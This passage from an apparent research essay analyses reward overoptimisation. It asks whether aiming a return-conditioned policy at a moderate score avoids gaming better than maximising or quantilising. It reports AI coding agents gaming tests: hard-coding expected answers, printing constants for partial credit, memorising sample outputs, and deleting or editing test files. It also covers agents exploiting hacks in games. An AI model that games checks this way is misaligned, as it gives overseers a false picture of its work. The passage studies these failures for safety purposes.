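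Heavy tails also weaken a common alternative to a moderate target, which is to penalise the policy for departing from a base model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed proxy returns, a policy can reach any average proxy return with arbitrarily little divergence. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but chooses trajectories with enormous scores slightly more often. A policy that keeps to a fixed target can't do this, because it avoids scores far above the target even when they would add very little divergence. The true value it obtains still depends on the curve at the target.

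#### How common are heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict how much people would like a text. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random text, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found only modest rewards. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and neither sampling nor a limited search can rule out a rare and very large error.

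Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that for general-purpose AI, the proxy leaves many ways for the gap between proxy and goal to grow, so harm from further optimisation is a plausible default. They also argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that it needs a principled limit. This supports stopping short of the maximum, but it doesn't identify a good target. The claim about the default is a judgement about unknown tails, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are mild evidence against it.

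### Errors that depend on the true return

Light-tailed errors haven't prevented overoptimisation in practice. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, strong optimisation of small reward models reduced true quality. Their theorems rule this out if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The researchers think it happened because the errors depended on quality.

One of their examples shows how little the error needs to depend on true return for a moderate target to yield more than a high one. True return V is standard normal. For trajectories with V between −1 and 1, the proxy's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. For all others, the proxy is exactly right. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of true return, and its errors have light tails. If every trajectory had the same error distribution, the expected true return at a proxy return of r would be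 r/5, which rises steadily with r. Instead, it peaks at about 0.91 near r = 1.7, then drops to 0.45 at r = 3 and 0.29 at r = 4.

Removing the error from the best trajectories thus makes a high target worse, because errors no longer lift good trajectories to the highest scores, and mediocre trajectories with large errors take their place. The same change helps the moderate target, which obtains 0.91 instead of the 0.34 that the straight line would have given. As the threshold rises, the average true return in this example tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre trajectories that reach extreme scores are most likely to have true returns near the top of the mediocre range. Their point still holds, since with independent errors the average would have grown without limit.

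When the error depends on the goal, selecting for a high proxy can also do worse than plain imitation. Majka and El-Mhamdi gave the goal an exponential distribution with mean 1 and made large errors more likely where the goal is small. As the proxy threshold rises, the goal's average value tends to 0, its minimum possible value. This happens faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail, the opposite of what one would expect if the error were independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse example, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail becomes heavier as the goal becomes more negative. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average goal tends to minus infinity.

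Readers of Thomas and Kwa's post objected more broadly to treating the gap between proxy and goal as noise. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but it wouldn't in a world where lifeless copies of people far outnumbered real ones. Someone who expects this kind of failure should think less about tails and more about where the usual relation between proxy and goal stops holding.

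### A limit on what is possible

In Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but only points within a certain distance of the origin can occur. Someone draws more and more points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, the selected points improve on both measures. Eventually, the selected point is near the edge where the proxy is as large as possible, and the goal there must be close to zero, whatever the correlation was among ordinary points.

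Garrabrant gives no numbers, so suppose U and V are standard normal with correlation 0.8 and the radius is 5. Without the boundary, the true return would average 0.8r at a score of r, but the boundary keeps V from exceeding √(25 − r²). The average true return follows 0.8r almost exactly up to r = 3, where it reaches 2.4. It peaks at about 2.7 near r = 3.7, then falls to 2.0 at r = 4.5, 0.9 at r = 4.9, and 0 at r = 5, where 0 is the only possible value.

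In this case, Garrabrant's advice to stay within the familiar domain means stopping near 3.7. The advice makes no difference for data of ordinary size, because fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 scores above the peak, and the best of 1,000 recorded trajectories would typically score about 3.2. A designer with 1,000 records should ask for the highest return they contain. Passing the peak is mainly a risk for a maximizer that can produce behaviour nobody has recorded, since a policy that imitates records rarely scores that high.

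With a tighter boundary of radius 2, however, the curve peaks at about 0.8 near r = 1.35, and about 3 percent of trajectories have a higher r. A data set of 1,000 trajectories would contain about 30 beyond the peak, so a target at the top of the data would be a mistake.

When the only error is regressional, Garrabrant still recommends the highest proxy value, so a designer who doesn't know which kind of error is present faces conflicting advice. The models offer some help, because true return falls faster above the peak than it rises below it. In the example with rare large errors, a target 0.8 below the peak loses 0.32 of true return, while a target 0.8 above it loses 0.65. With the boundary at radius 5, the corresponding losses are 0.39 and 0.73. A designer who knows roughly where the peak lies should therefore aim somewhat below it.

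### A good that the proxy leaves out

The proxies so far have overstated value, but a proxy may instead omit something valuable that competes for the same resources as what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person values, with a limit on how much of them is possible at once. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

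In their main illustration, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens if the designers reward any other pair.

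*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses a smaller example with two goods, such as happiness x and beauty y. The true value is V = x + y, the proxy is U = x, and a state is feasible if neither good is negative and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of only 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is general. If optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy counts. The score would then rise, so the original state could not have been a maximum. The proof assumes that every attribute uses up some resources. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's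 post considered this misleading, because in the real world one can often improve some things without harming others. That criticism is fair when the theorem is applied to wasteful situations, but it has less force near the limit of what is possible.

#### When is the end state bad?

Driving omitted attributes to their minimum isn't always harmful, so the argument needs a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume compactness, meaning that for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either break the resource limit or reduce utility below that level. They show that optimising the proxy then eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

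Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attributes may have a floor that prevents serious harm. In the example with two goods, maximizing x in a world that starts at x = y = 2 raises its value from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

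Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so a state that maximizes the proxy can't be one of the best. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. A world that starts at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, satisfies Actual Balance, but one that starts at x = y = 2 doesn't.

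Neth stresses that these results concern the long run. They describe where maximization ends but don't cover the intermediate states that a moderate target would select. Neth's remedy is to stop optimizing when things get worse, which requires someone to notice the decline.

#### What a lower target obtains

In the example with two goods, the hidden cost U − V equals −y, so the proxy never overstates the true return. It fails because a high enough score leaves no resources for y. The true-return curve is

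E[V | U = r] = r + E[y | x = r]

and it falls where another point of x costs more than a point of y on average. At the maximum of x, y must be 0. At x = 3, the limit allows any y from 0 to about 3.6, and the true value can be anything from 3 to 6.6. The lower target leaves room for the omitted good but does nothing to supply it. The base distribution determines how much of that room the recorded agents used.

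| How recorded agents set y | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 4.25 | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Anywhere in the feasible range, evenly | 4 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.25 | about 3.7 |
| As high as possible | 6 | 6.6 | 6 | 4.25 | about 3.3 |

People who cared about beauty as well as happiness, and who wasted little, would leave records like those in the bottom row. For such records, a target of 3 yields a true value of 6.6, over 2 points more than the highest target.

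Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any increase in the proxy also increases true value. If a designer could select only records with y = 3, the best target would again be the highest available, x ≈ 3.6, with a true value of about 6.6. But this requires measuring y, and as Neth points out, designers usually leave a feature out of the proxy because they can't measure it.

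Records from agents that already pursued only x would resemble the top row. In that case, lowering the target from 4.25 to 3 loses 1.25 points of true value without adding any beauty.

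## Which gaming trajectories score moderately?

The case for a moderate target depends on gaming trajectories mostly scoring near the top, as in the boat race, where circling in the lagoon scores higher than any honest finish. Some exploits score much lower. If gaming trajectories often score moderately, or honest ones rarely do, a policy with a moderate target will imitate a lot of gaming.

### The odds of gaming at a given score

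Let G stand for gaming trajectories and H for all the others, which we can call honest. By Bayes' rule, the odds of gaming among trajectories with proxy return r are

P(G | U = r) / P(H | U = r) = [P(G) / P(H)] × [P(U = r | G) / P(U = r | H)]

The first factor is the odds of gaming in the base distribution D. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that gaming scores exactly r divided by the probability that honest work does. In the earlier example of boats passing the lagoon, the ratio at a score of 80 was either a quarter or 2, depending on how many lagoon boats ended with that score.

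P(U = r | G) and P(U = r | H) each sum to 1 over all scores, so if their ratio is below 1 at some scores, it must be above 1 at others. The formula doesn't guarantee that the ratio is smallest at moderate scores. Where it is smallest depends on how highly the available exploits score compared with honest work.

The share of gaming isn't all that matters. If honest trajectories have no hidden cost, then

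E[V | U = r] = r − P(G | U = r) × E[c | G, U = r]

so a large number of slight exaggerations may do less harm than a few worthless trajectories.

The odds of gaming in D can already be high. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and the agents gamed more than half of their runs. The rate was 82.5 percent on a task with overlapping entities, but only 16.3 percent on a classification task with no real signal. A prompt that drew attention to validity lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points. At 82.5 percent, the odds of gaming are 4.7 to 1, so even if gamed runs were 4.7 times less likely than honest runs to score at the target, the target would select equal numbers of each. Ordinary records should contain less gaming than records from tasks built to tempt agents, unless they come from agents that have already trained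 on the proxy.

### An example with three outputs

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes a language model with three possible outputs. The proxy puts a weight of 0.6 on an output's true value and 0.4 on a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the preference data.

| Output | Share of base distribution | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
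|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gaming | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Plain imitation gives an average true value of 0.743. Gans uses the example to show that strongly optimising the proxy always produces the gaming output, which has a true value of 0.4. A policy with a target of 0.64 also always produces the gaming output, but a target of 0.62 selects only the good output, which has a true value of 0.9.

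This success depends on a gap of 0.02 between the two scores. If the gaming output's spurious feature were 0.95 instead of 1.0, its proxy score would also be 0.62, and the average true value at that target would be

(0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4) / 0.51 = 0.88

A policy that can't distinguish 0.62 from 0.64 would get the same result with the original scores. The loss is small because good work is 24.5 times as common as gaming. If good work were instead as rare as gaming, at 2 percent each, and the other 96 percent of outputs were mediocre, the average at 0.62 would fall to 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.60 from plain imitation.

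If the exploit is weaker, the highest target can be better than a moderate one. With a spurious feature of 0.6, the gaming output scores 0.48, the same as the mediocre one. Only good work then gets the highest score in the data, 0.62, while a target of 0.48 gives an average true value of 0.59.

### Exploits with a capped payoff

Coding agents provide the clearest documented cases, because their proxy is usually a set of tests. A weak model rarely passes every test, so developers sometimes add partial credit to give it something to learn from. An exploit that earns only this partial credit scores below the maximum.

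*Agnostics* (2025) describes gaming that earned a moderate score. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open language model, to solve programming-contest problems in the language Lua. Normally, a program earned 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. In a side experiment, a program also earned 0.2 for a wrong answer if it finished without an error. The two models trained this way improved faster at collecting the partial reward than at earning the full one. They often produced what they called a "draft" answer, with a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0". They fully solved 13.3 and 15.6 percent of held-out problems, compared with 24.8 percent for the model trained without partial credit.

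A return-conditioned policy trained on these programs would rarely reproduce the trick with a target of 1, because printing "0" almost never passes every test. With a target of 0.2, it would reproduce both the trick and honest attempts that went wrong.

The cap can also be much higher. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a staged reward because many failing programs crashed or printed nothing. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that only prints "0" would therefore earn at least 0.6, above the midpoint of the scale. A target of exactly 0.6 selects only programs that pass no tests, including genuine attempts, whereas a target of 0.8 requires passing half the tests.

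Developers can remove partial credit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers rewarded a program only if it passed all the sampled tests within a time limit, to keep the model from printing memorised answers or handling only the easy edge cases. An all-or-nothing reward leaves no moderate score to target, and runs with the top score may still have gamed the task. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) studied a collection of agent runs with this kind of reward. In the cleaned data, 5,902 runs earned the reward, and 2,386 of them (40 percent) had gamed the task. The collection's creators had prompted agents to cheat, so 40 percent is not a natural rate. But no choice of target could separate the gamed runs from the 3,516 honest ones, because they all had the same score.

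### Poor work topped up by gaming

An agent that can't solve a problem may game a few of the tests and still fail others. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and a folder where they could read and edit most of the tests. The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. On three of these, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the expected answers into its program, each time for only a small subset of the tests. At least two of the three programs still failed some visible tests. In many such cases, the agent then also tried to write a legitimate solution.

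Claude Code more often used a heuristic, such as solving small inputs by brute force and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant gaming, because they may be an agent's best effort. Such a heuristic raises the score of a program that solves only part of the problem.

*X-Coder* (2026) provides a second set of counts, for a coding model trained with the fraction of tests passed as its reward. Late in training, the model occasionally gamed edge cases for partial rewards. Its developers then manually inspected 700 programs it wrote for a separate benchmark and found gaming in 60. Of these, 56 contained memorised sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a degenerate guess.

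| Programs inspected | Gaming among passing programs | Gaming among failing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, including heuristics | 7 of 70 (10%) | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| X-Coder | 1 of 566 (0.2%) | 59 of 134 (44%) |

For Claude Code, passing means passing all the visible tests, and for X-Coder it means solving the benchmark problem. Gaming was more common among failing programs in both cases, with a likelihood ratio for failing of 1.8 for Claude Code and 8.4 for X-Coder. A policy that imitated only failing programs would therefore game more than one that imitated all programs.

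These counts are weaker evidence about middling scores than they appear. All 59 failing X-Coder programs failed every hidden test, so by that measure they score at the bottom, though they would score higher on a test suite that included the samples they had memorised. For Claude Code, the difference comes almost entirely from heuristics, because hard-coding occurred only three times. The other two agents add little evidence. Codex gamed or used a heuristic only twice, and all of Gemini CLI's flagged runs passed, but it had deleted or edited the test files after writing a correct solution. Neither study broke down gaming by the fraction of tests passed, which a designer would need to choose a target.

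Some exploits score near the top. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a program that was just a lookup table of answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the coding agent AIDE selected it because of its high visible score. With a target of 50 percent, AIDE would probably not have selected it.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, though. More often, a program handled each feature separately and broke down when features had to work together. One agent wrote isolated handlers for the features of an SQL database, and the program failed when a query combined them. A lower target seems unlikely to help here. An agent that implements only half the features, each in isolation, might pass about half the visible tests and still fail whenever two of those features must share information.

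### Gaming for part of an episode

An agent may also work honestly for a while before it discovers an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with agents that played a series of games and remembered the earlier ones. The agents often played several games, both winning and losing some, before they found the hack. Once an agent had used the hack, it almost always did so again. The experiment covered 20 trajectories for each of three models. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

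Agents that discover an exploit late get moderate total scores. In a made-up example, suppose each agent plays ten games, winning 40 percent of the games it plays honestly and every game in which it uses the exploit. In the records, 10 percent of agents find the exploit and use it from then on. They play between zero and nine honest games first, with each number equally likely.

| Games won | Probability if gaming | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Share that gamed |
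|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4% | 25.1% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 7 | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.01% | 1,600 | 99% |

A target of 7 is far safer than a target of 10, but it still selects nearly three times as much gaming as imitation does. A target of 4, the average for honest play, selects less than a third as much as imitation. When an exploit earns more reward the longer an agent uses it, the designer should therefore choose a target score typical of honest work, which may be below the middle of the scale.

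The policy can also turn to gaming in the middle of an episode, because each lost game leaves it with the same remaining target and fewer games. Suppose it starts with a target of 7 and plays honestly for five games, winning two. It must now win all five remaining games. Only about 1 percent of honest agents do this, so most of the recorded agents that played honestly for five games and then won the next five (64 percent) used the exploit. Without a target, the share is about 5 percent. A bad start can make a moderate target hard to reach honestly, and the policy then copies the agents that gamed.

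### Honest work that either fails or fully succeeds

The likelihood ratio can also be large simply because honest attempts rarely earn moderate scores. In programming tasks, for example, a correct program passes all the tests, while a single error may make every answer wrong.

*X-Coder* reports how often language models partly or fully solved its synthetic programming problems. Programs written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open reasoning model, passed between 40 and 60 percent of the tests on 17.6 percent of problems, and all the tests on 23.7 percent. For the stronger GPT-5-High, those shares were 6.5 percent and 67 percent. Moderate scores from honest attempts are therefore common for some models, but they become rarer as models improve.

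Suppose that these programs were all honest, that 10 percent of the trajectories in D are gaming, and that a fifth of the gaming trajectories pass between 40 and 60 percent of the tests. If the honest work resembles that of DeepSeek-R1-0528, gaming makes up 11 percent of the trajectories in this range. If the honest work resembles that of GPT-5-High, the share is 26 percent, even though the gaming hasn't changed.

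Faulty tests can have the opposite effect. *X-Coder* suggests that GPT-5-High's very low pass rates often indicate an ambiguous or unsolvable problem, or wrong answers in the tests. Gabor and colleagues found nine ambiguous problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On some of these, the expected answer was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. None of them did so on more than 2 percent of the fair problems. An honest solution to an ambiguous problem may earn only partial marks, and full marks suggest gaming, so a moderate target would be the better choice there.

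### Demonstrators who aimed at a cutoff

People who need a certain score have a reason to game up to that score and no further. The New York Regents exams, which the state's high school students take to graduate, are an unusually well-measured example. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined about 1.63 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65, and teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams.

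The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the cutoffs. At those scores, they found fewer exams just below a cutoff than expected from the curve, and more at or just above it. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Dee and colleagues estimate that graders inflated 5.7 percent of all exams, and 43.9 percent of those with scores close enough to a cutoff to be worth changing.

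The graders were responsible, not the students, because only graders had the charts that convert raw marks into final scores, and a student could hardly aim for exactly 65 without them. State rules also required teachers to grade maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, which gave them a chance to find an extra point. The researchers found little evidence that school accountability rules or performance pay explained the inflation. They think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

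A rough calculation suggests that a target of 65 could select mostly inflated exams. Suppose that each score from 60 to 65 would have been equally common without inflation, and that graders raised 44 percent of the exams between 60 and 64 to exactly 65. There would then be 2.2 inflated exams for every honest 65, so 69 percent of the exams at that score would be inflated, compared with about 6 percent overall. On the real exams, the inflation was less concentrated because some inflated scores ended a few points above the cutoff. In English, for example, one more essay point could raise a score from 63 to 67.

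The hidden loss is small when measured in exam points. In the calculation, graders add an average of three points to an inflated exam, so exams scored 65 deserve about 63. The consequences for students were larger. Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. They think some students who advanced this way lacked a solid foundation in the introductory material.

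A return-conditioned policy trained on these students' answers and final scores would produce work worth about 63 when its target was 65. If it were trained on the graders' actions instead, it might learn to inflate borderline exams. AI agents that had to reach a set score could produce similar data, and a designer might well choose that score as the return target because it counts as good enough.

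Gaming of this kind affects only a narrow range of scores. Someone who can comfortably pass without cheating has no reason to do it, so scores well above a cutoff should be mostly free of cheating. In the Regents data, a target of 64 or 72 would have avoided nearly all the inflation around 65. Scores around 75 and 85, which some colleges and schools used as their own cutoffs, also showed signs of slight inflation.

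The inflation also depended on the grading rules. It fell by about 80 percent in 2011, when the state told schools to stop regrading exams that had just missed a cutoff. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading at central sites.

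## Does a moderate target protect better than choosing from the top fraction?

A return-conditioned policy can also act as a quantilizer. *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Benjamin Kolb, 2025), a project proposal for the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes quantilizing as sampling trajectories from a trusted distribution on the condition that they score at least β. The fraction q is then the share of trajectories in that distribution that score at least β. If a network takes exact targets, the designer can get the same effect by drawing each target at random from the recorded returns of at least β. With a moderate target, the designer instead gives the same network one middling return every time.

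In the idealised case, a target of r yields the value of the true-return curve at r. A quantilizer yields the curve's average over scores above β, weighted by how common each score is. The curve's maximum is at least as high as that average, so a designer who knew the whole curve could always find a single target at least as good as the quantilizer.

That target need not be moderate. In the earlier example with rare large errors, the best single target gives an average true return of 1.84, compared with 1.36 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and at most about 1.40 for any other fraction. But only targets between about 1.8 and 3.4 beat the quantilizer with q = 0.1, and a score of 1.8 is already at the 93rd percentile. A target of 1, which is closer to what most people would call moderate, gives only 0.79.

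Moderate targets do better when large errors are common. The *AISC team report* (2023), from an earlier AI Safety Camp project, includes a model in which the true return is standard normal and the error is normal, with a standard deviation drawn for each option from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3. The average true return peaks at about 0.6, near a score of 2, and roughly a fifth of the options score higher. The top tenth of options by score average only about 0.3.

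The team concluded that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors could simply choose the option with the highest expected true value. They doubted that anyone could obtain such beliefs in practice, because designers tend to have little data about the true value of the best options. Without such beliefs, we have to compare the two rules by what they guarantee.

### Equal probability, equal guarantee

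Taylor's bound covers many more rules than the quantilizer. Let S be any set of trajectories that has probability p under D, and assume again that hidden cost is never negative. A policy that samples D within S has an expected hidden cost of

E[c | S] = (1/p) Σ D(τ) c(τ) ≤ k/p

where the sum runs over the trajectories in S. The proxy scores play no part in this calculation, so a moderate band and a top fraction of equal probability have the same bound. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor lets an adversary choose the errors, subject only to the limit on their average over D. An adversary who knows the rule can put all the hidden cost in the moderate band as easily as at the top. Since the top fraction has the highest average proxy return of any set with its probability, it also has the best guarantee.

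Suppose the proxy return U is standard normal and k = 0.1. The top tenth of trajectories has an average proxy return of 1.75. The band from 0.79 to 1.21 also contains about a tenth of the trajectories, but its average is 0.99. The expected hidden cost is at most about 1 under either rule, so the average true return is at least about 0.75 for the top tenth and at least about 0 for the band.

The band is the better choice only if the designer has some reason to think hidden cost lies mainly at the top. If all of it falls on the top 1 percent of trajectories, the band earns 0.99 and the top tenth earns 0.75. If all of it falls inside the band, the band earns about 0 and the top tenth earns 1.75.

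Between these extremes, let s be the share of all hidden cost that falls in the top fraction, and b the share that falls in the band. The band earns more true return when

(s − b) × k/p > E[U | top fraction] − E[U | band]

In this example the right side is 0.77 and k/p is 1, so the top tenth must contain at least 77 percent of all the hidden cost for the band to do better. If k were below 0.077, the band could not do better however the costs were distributed. If k were 1, s would only need to exceed b by about 8 percentage points. The case for a moderate target is therefore strongest when hidden costs are large and concentrated at high scores.

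Where gaming is concentrated depends partly on what people gain from a high score. In the discussion under *When to use quantilization*, a commenter imagines a school that pays teachers according to their students' test results. If pay rises with every point, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. With a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, and only weak teachers still need to do it. Gaming is then concentrated just above the threshold, as with the Regents exams, so choosing from the top fraction would be safer than aiming near the threshold.

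#### Narrow targets

The guarantee also depends on how precisely a policy follows its target. If a policy with a target of 1.0 always finishes within 0.01 of it, only about 0.5 percent of trajectories in D fall in that range, and the expected hidden cost can be as high as 21. A quantilizer with the same bound would choose from the top 0.5 percent, where the average proxy return is 2.9. A policy that follows its target loosely draws on more of D, so it can have a better guarantee than one that follows it precisely.

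Taylor's argument does support a moderate target over a high target of the same width. If the policy finishes within 0.2 of its target, a target of 1.0 covers 9.7 percent of D and a target of 2.5 covers 0.7 percent, so the bounds on expected hidden cost are about 1 and 14 respectively. Moderate returns are more common, so an adversary with a fixed budget of hidden cost can do less damage to each of them. A designer who must choose a single target return therefore has a reason to choose a moderate one, even without knowing where the proxy fails.

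### When any reward may be corrupt

Everitt and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which an agent has no trusted records and must learn by acting. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, they define a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rule for how actions lead from state to state, and true reward for each state, which lies between 0 and 1. They add a corruption function that converts the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In the boat race, this function raises the reward in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

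An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards from the start. If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer. This is because each possible world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards, but with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

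Everitt and colleagues then made the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt and that the agent can reach every state and stay there. They also assumed, as in their guarantee for quantilising agents, that at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward of δ or more. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt.

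More surprisingly, the same is true of an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. This agent starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, but it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It therefore typically settles on the value of the observed reward that, according to its beliefs, best indicates a high true reward.

Suppose there are N states and the agent settles in one with an observed reward of 0.7. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state's true reward is 1/N, the lowest possible in the proof, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt in this second world. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it stays where it is and loses 1 − 1/N at every step. With 1,000 states, that is 99.9 percent of the available reward.

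The favoured value in this argument can be any number, so preferring a moderate reward does not avoid the problem. A policy with an exact target picks at random among all states whose reward equals the target, which helps only if there are many such states. The proof allows every state to have a different reward, so there may be only one state at the target.

#### What random choice adds

The quantilising agent in the same paper chooses at random among all states that show at least δ. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3 percent of the time, and its regret is at most

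1 − (1 − √0.001)² ≈ 0.06

per step. No comparable guarantee exists for an agent that chooses among states showing about 0.7. The assumptions ensure a minimum number of states above each threshold, but they don't ensure that any state lies near 0.7.

Random choice is a useful precaution because corrupt states often coincide with the states an agent prefers. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues note that random choice would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were themselves distributed at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs, which programmers can't always rule out.

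This explanation favours moderate targets somewhat more than the theorem does. A maximizer pursues an inflated reward whenever it is the highest available, but a policy with a target of 0.7 is affected only if the inflated reward is about 0.7. With that target, the robot in the shower example would have no reason to stand in the shower. However, an exploit can lift poor work into the middle of the scale, or demonstrators may aim for a cutoff, as the Regents graders did. In those cases, the adversary's choice is quite realistic for a moderate target too.

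### A target of 0.9 in the gridworld

Everitt and colleagues tested their agents in a gridworld, a simulated board of 25 tiles where the agent moves from tile to tile. One, two or four tiles were goals with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Empty tiles were worth 0.1, and walking into a wall earned nothing.

They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The first took the action with the highest estimate 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. The second, softmax, chose among all actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

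| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 4 goals | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 1 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did far better, though their results varied widely between runs because each agent settled on one tile. Choosing among the five high-reward tiles with equal probability would give an average true reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to what they earned. With one goal tile, choosing this way would give 0.45, but all three quantilising agents earned less, and two of them much less, so they must have ended up on the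 corrupt tile well over half the time.

An agent that looked for a tile showing exactly 0.9 would have done better in every version. It would have ignored the corrupt tile and earned 0.9 per step, even with a single goal tile. This setup is ideal for an exact target because every goal tile shows the same reward and the corrupt tile shows a different one.

The advantage disappears if the corrupt tile also shows 0.9. Aiming for exactly 0.9 then means choosing evenly at random among the same tiles as before, which gives an average true reward of 0.72 with four goal tiles and 0.45 with one. If the goal tiles are worth 1 and the corrupt tile shows 0.9, aiming for 0.9 yields no true reward, while choosing evenly among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile yields an average of 0.8. Q-learning would do best in that version.

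#### A target for the whole episode

A return-conditioned policy aims for a total reward that different behaviours can reach. An agent that spends eight-ninths of its time on the original corrupt tile and the rest on empty tiles has an average observed reward of 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.9, but an average true reward of only 0.01. A policy with a target of 0.9 per step would imitate this agent and one that stays on a goal tile in proportion to how common each is in the records.

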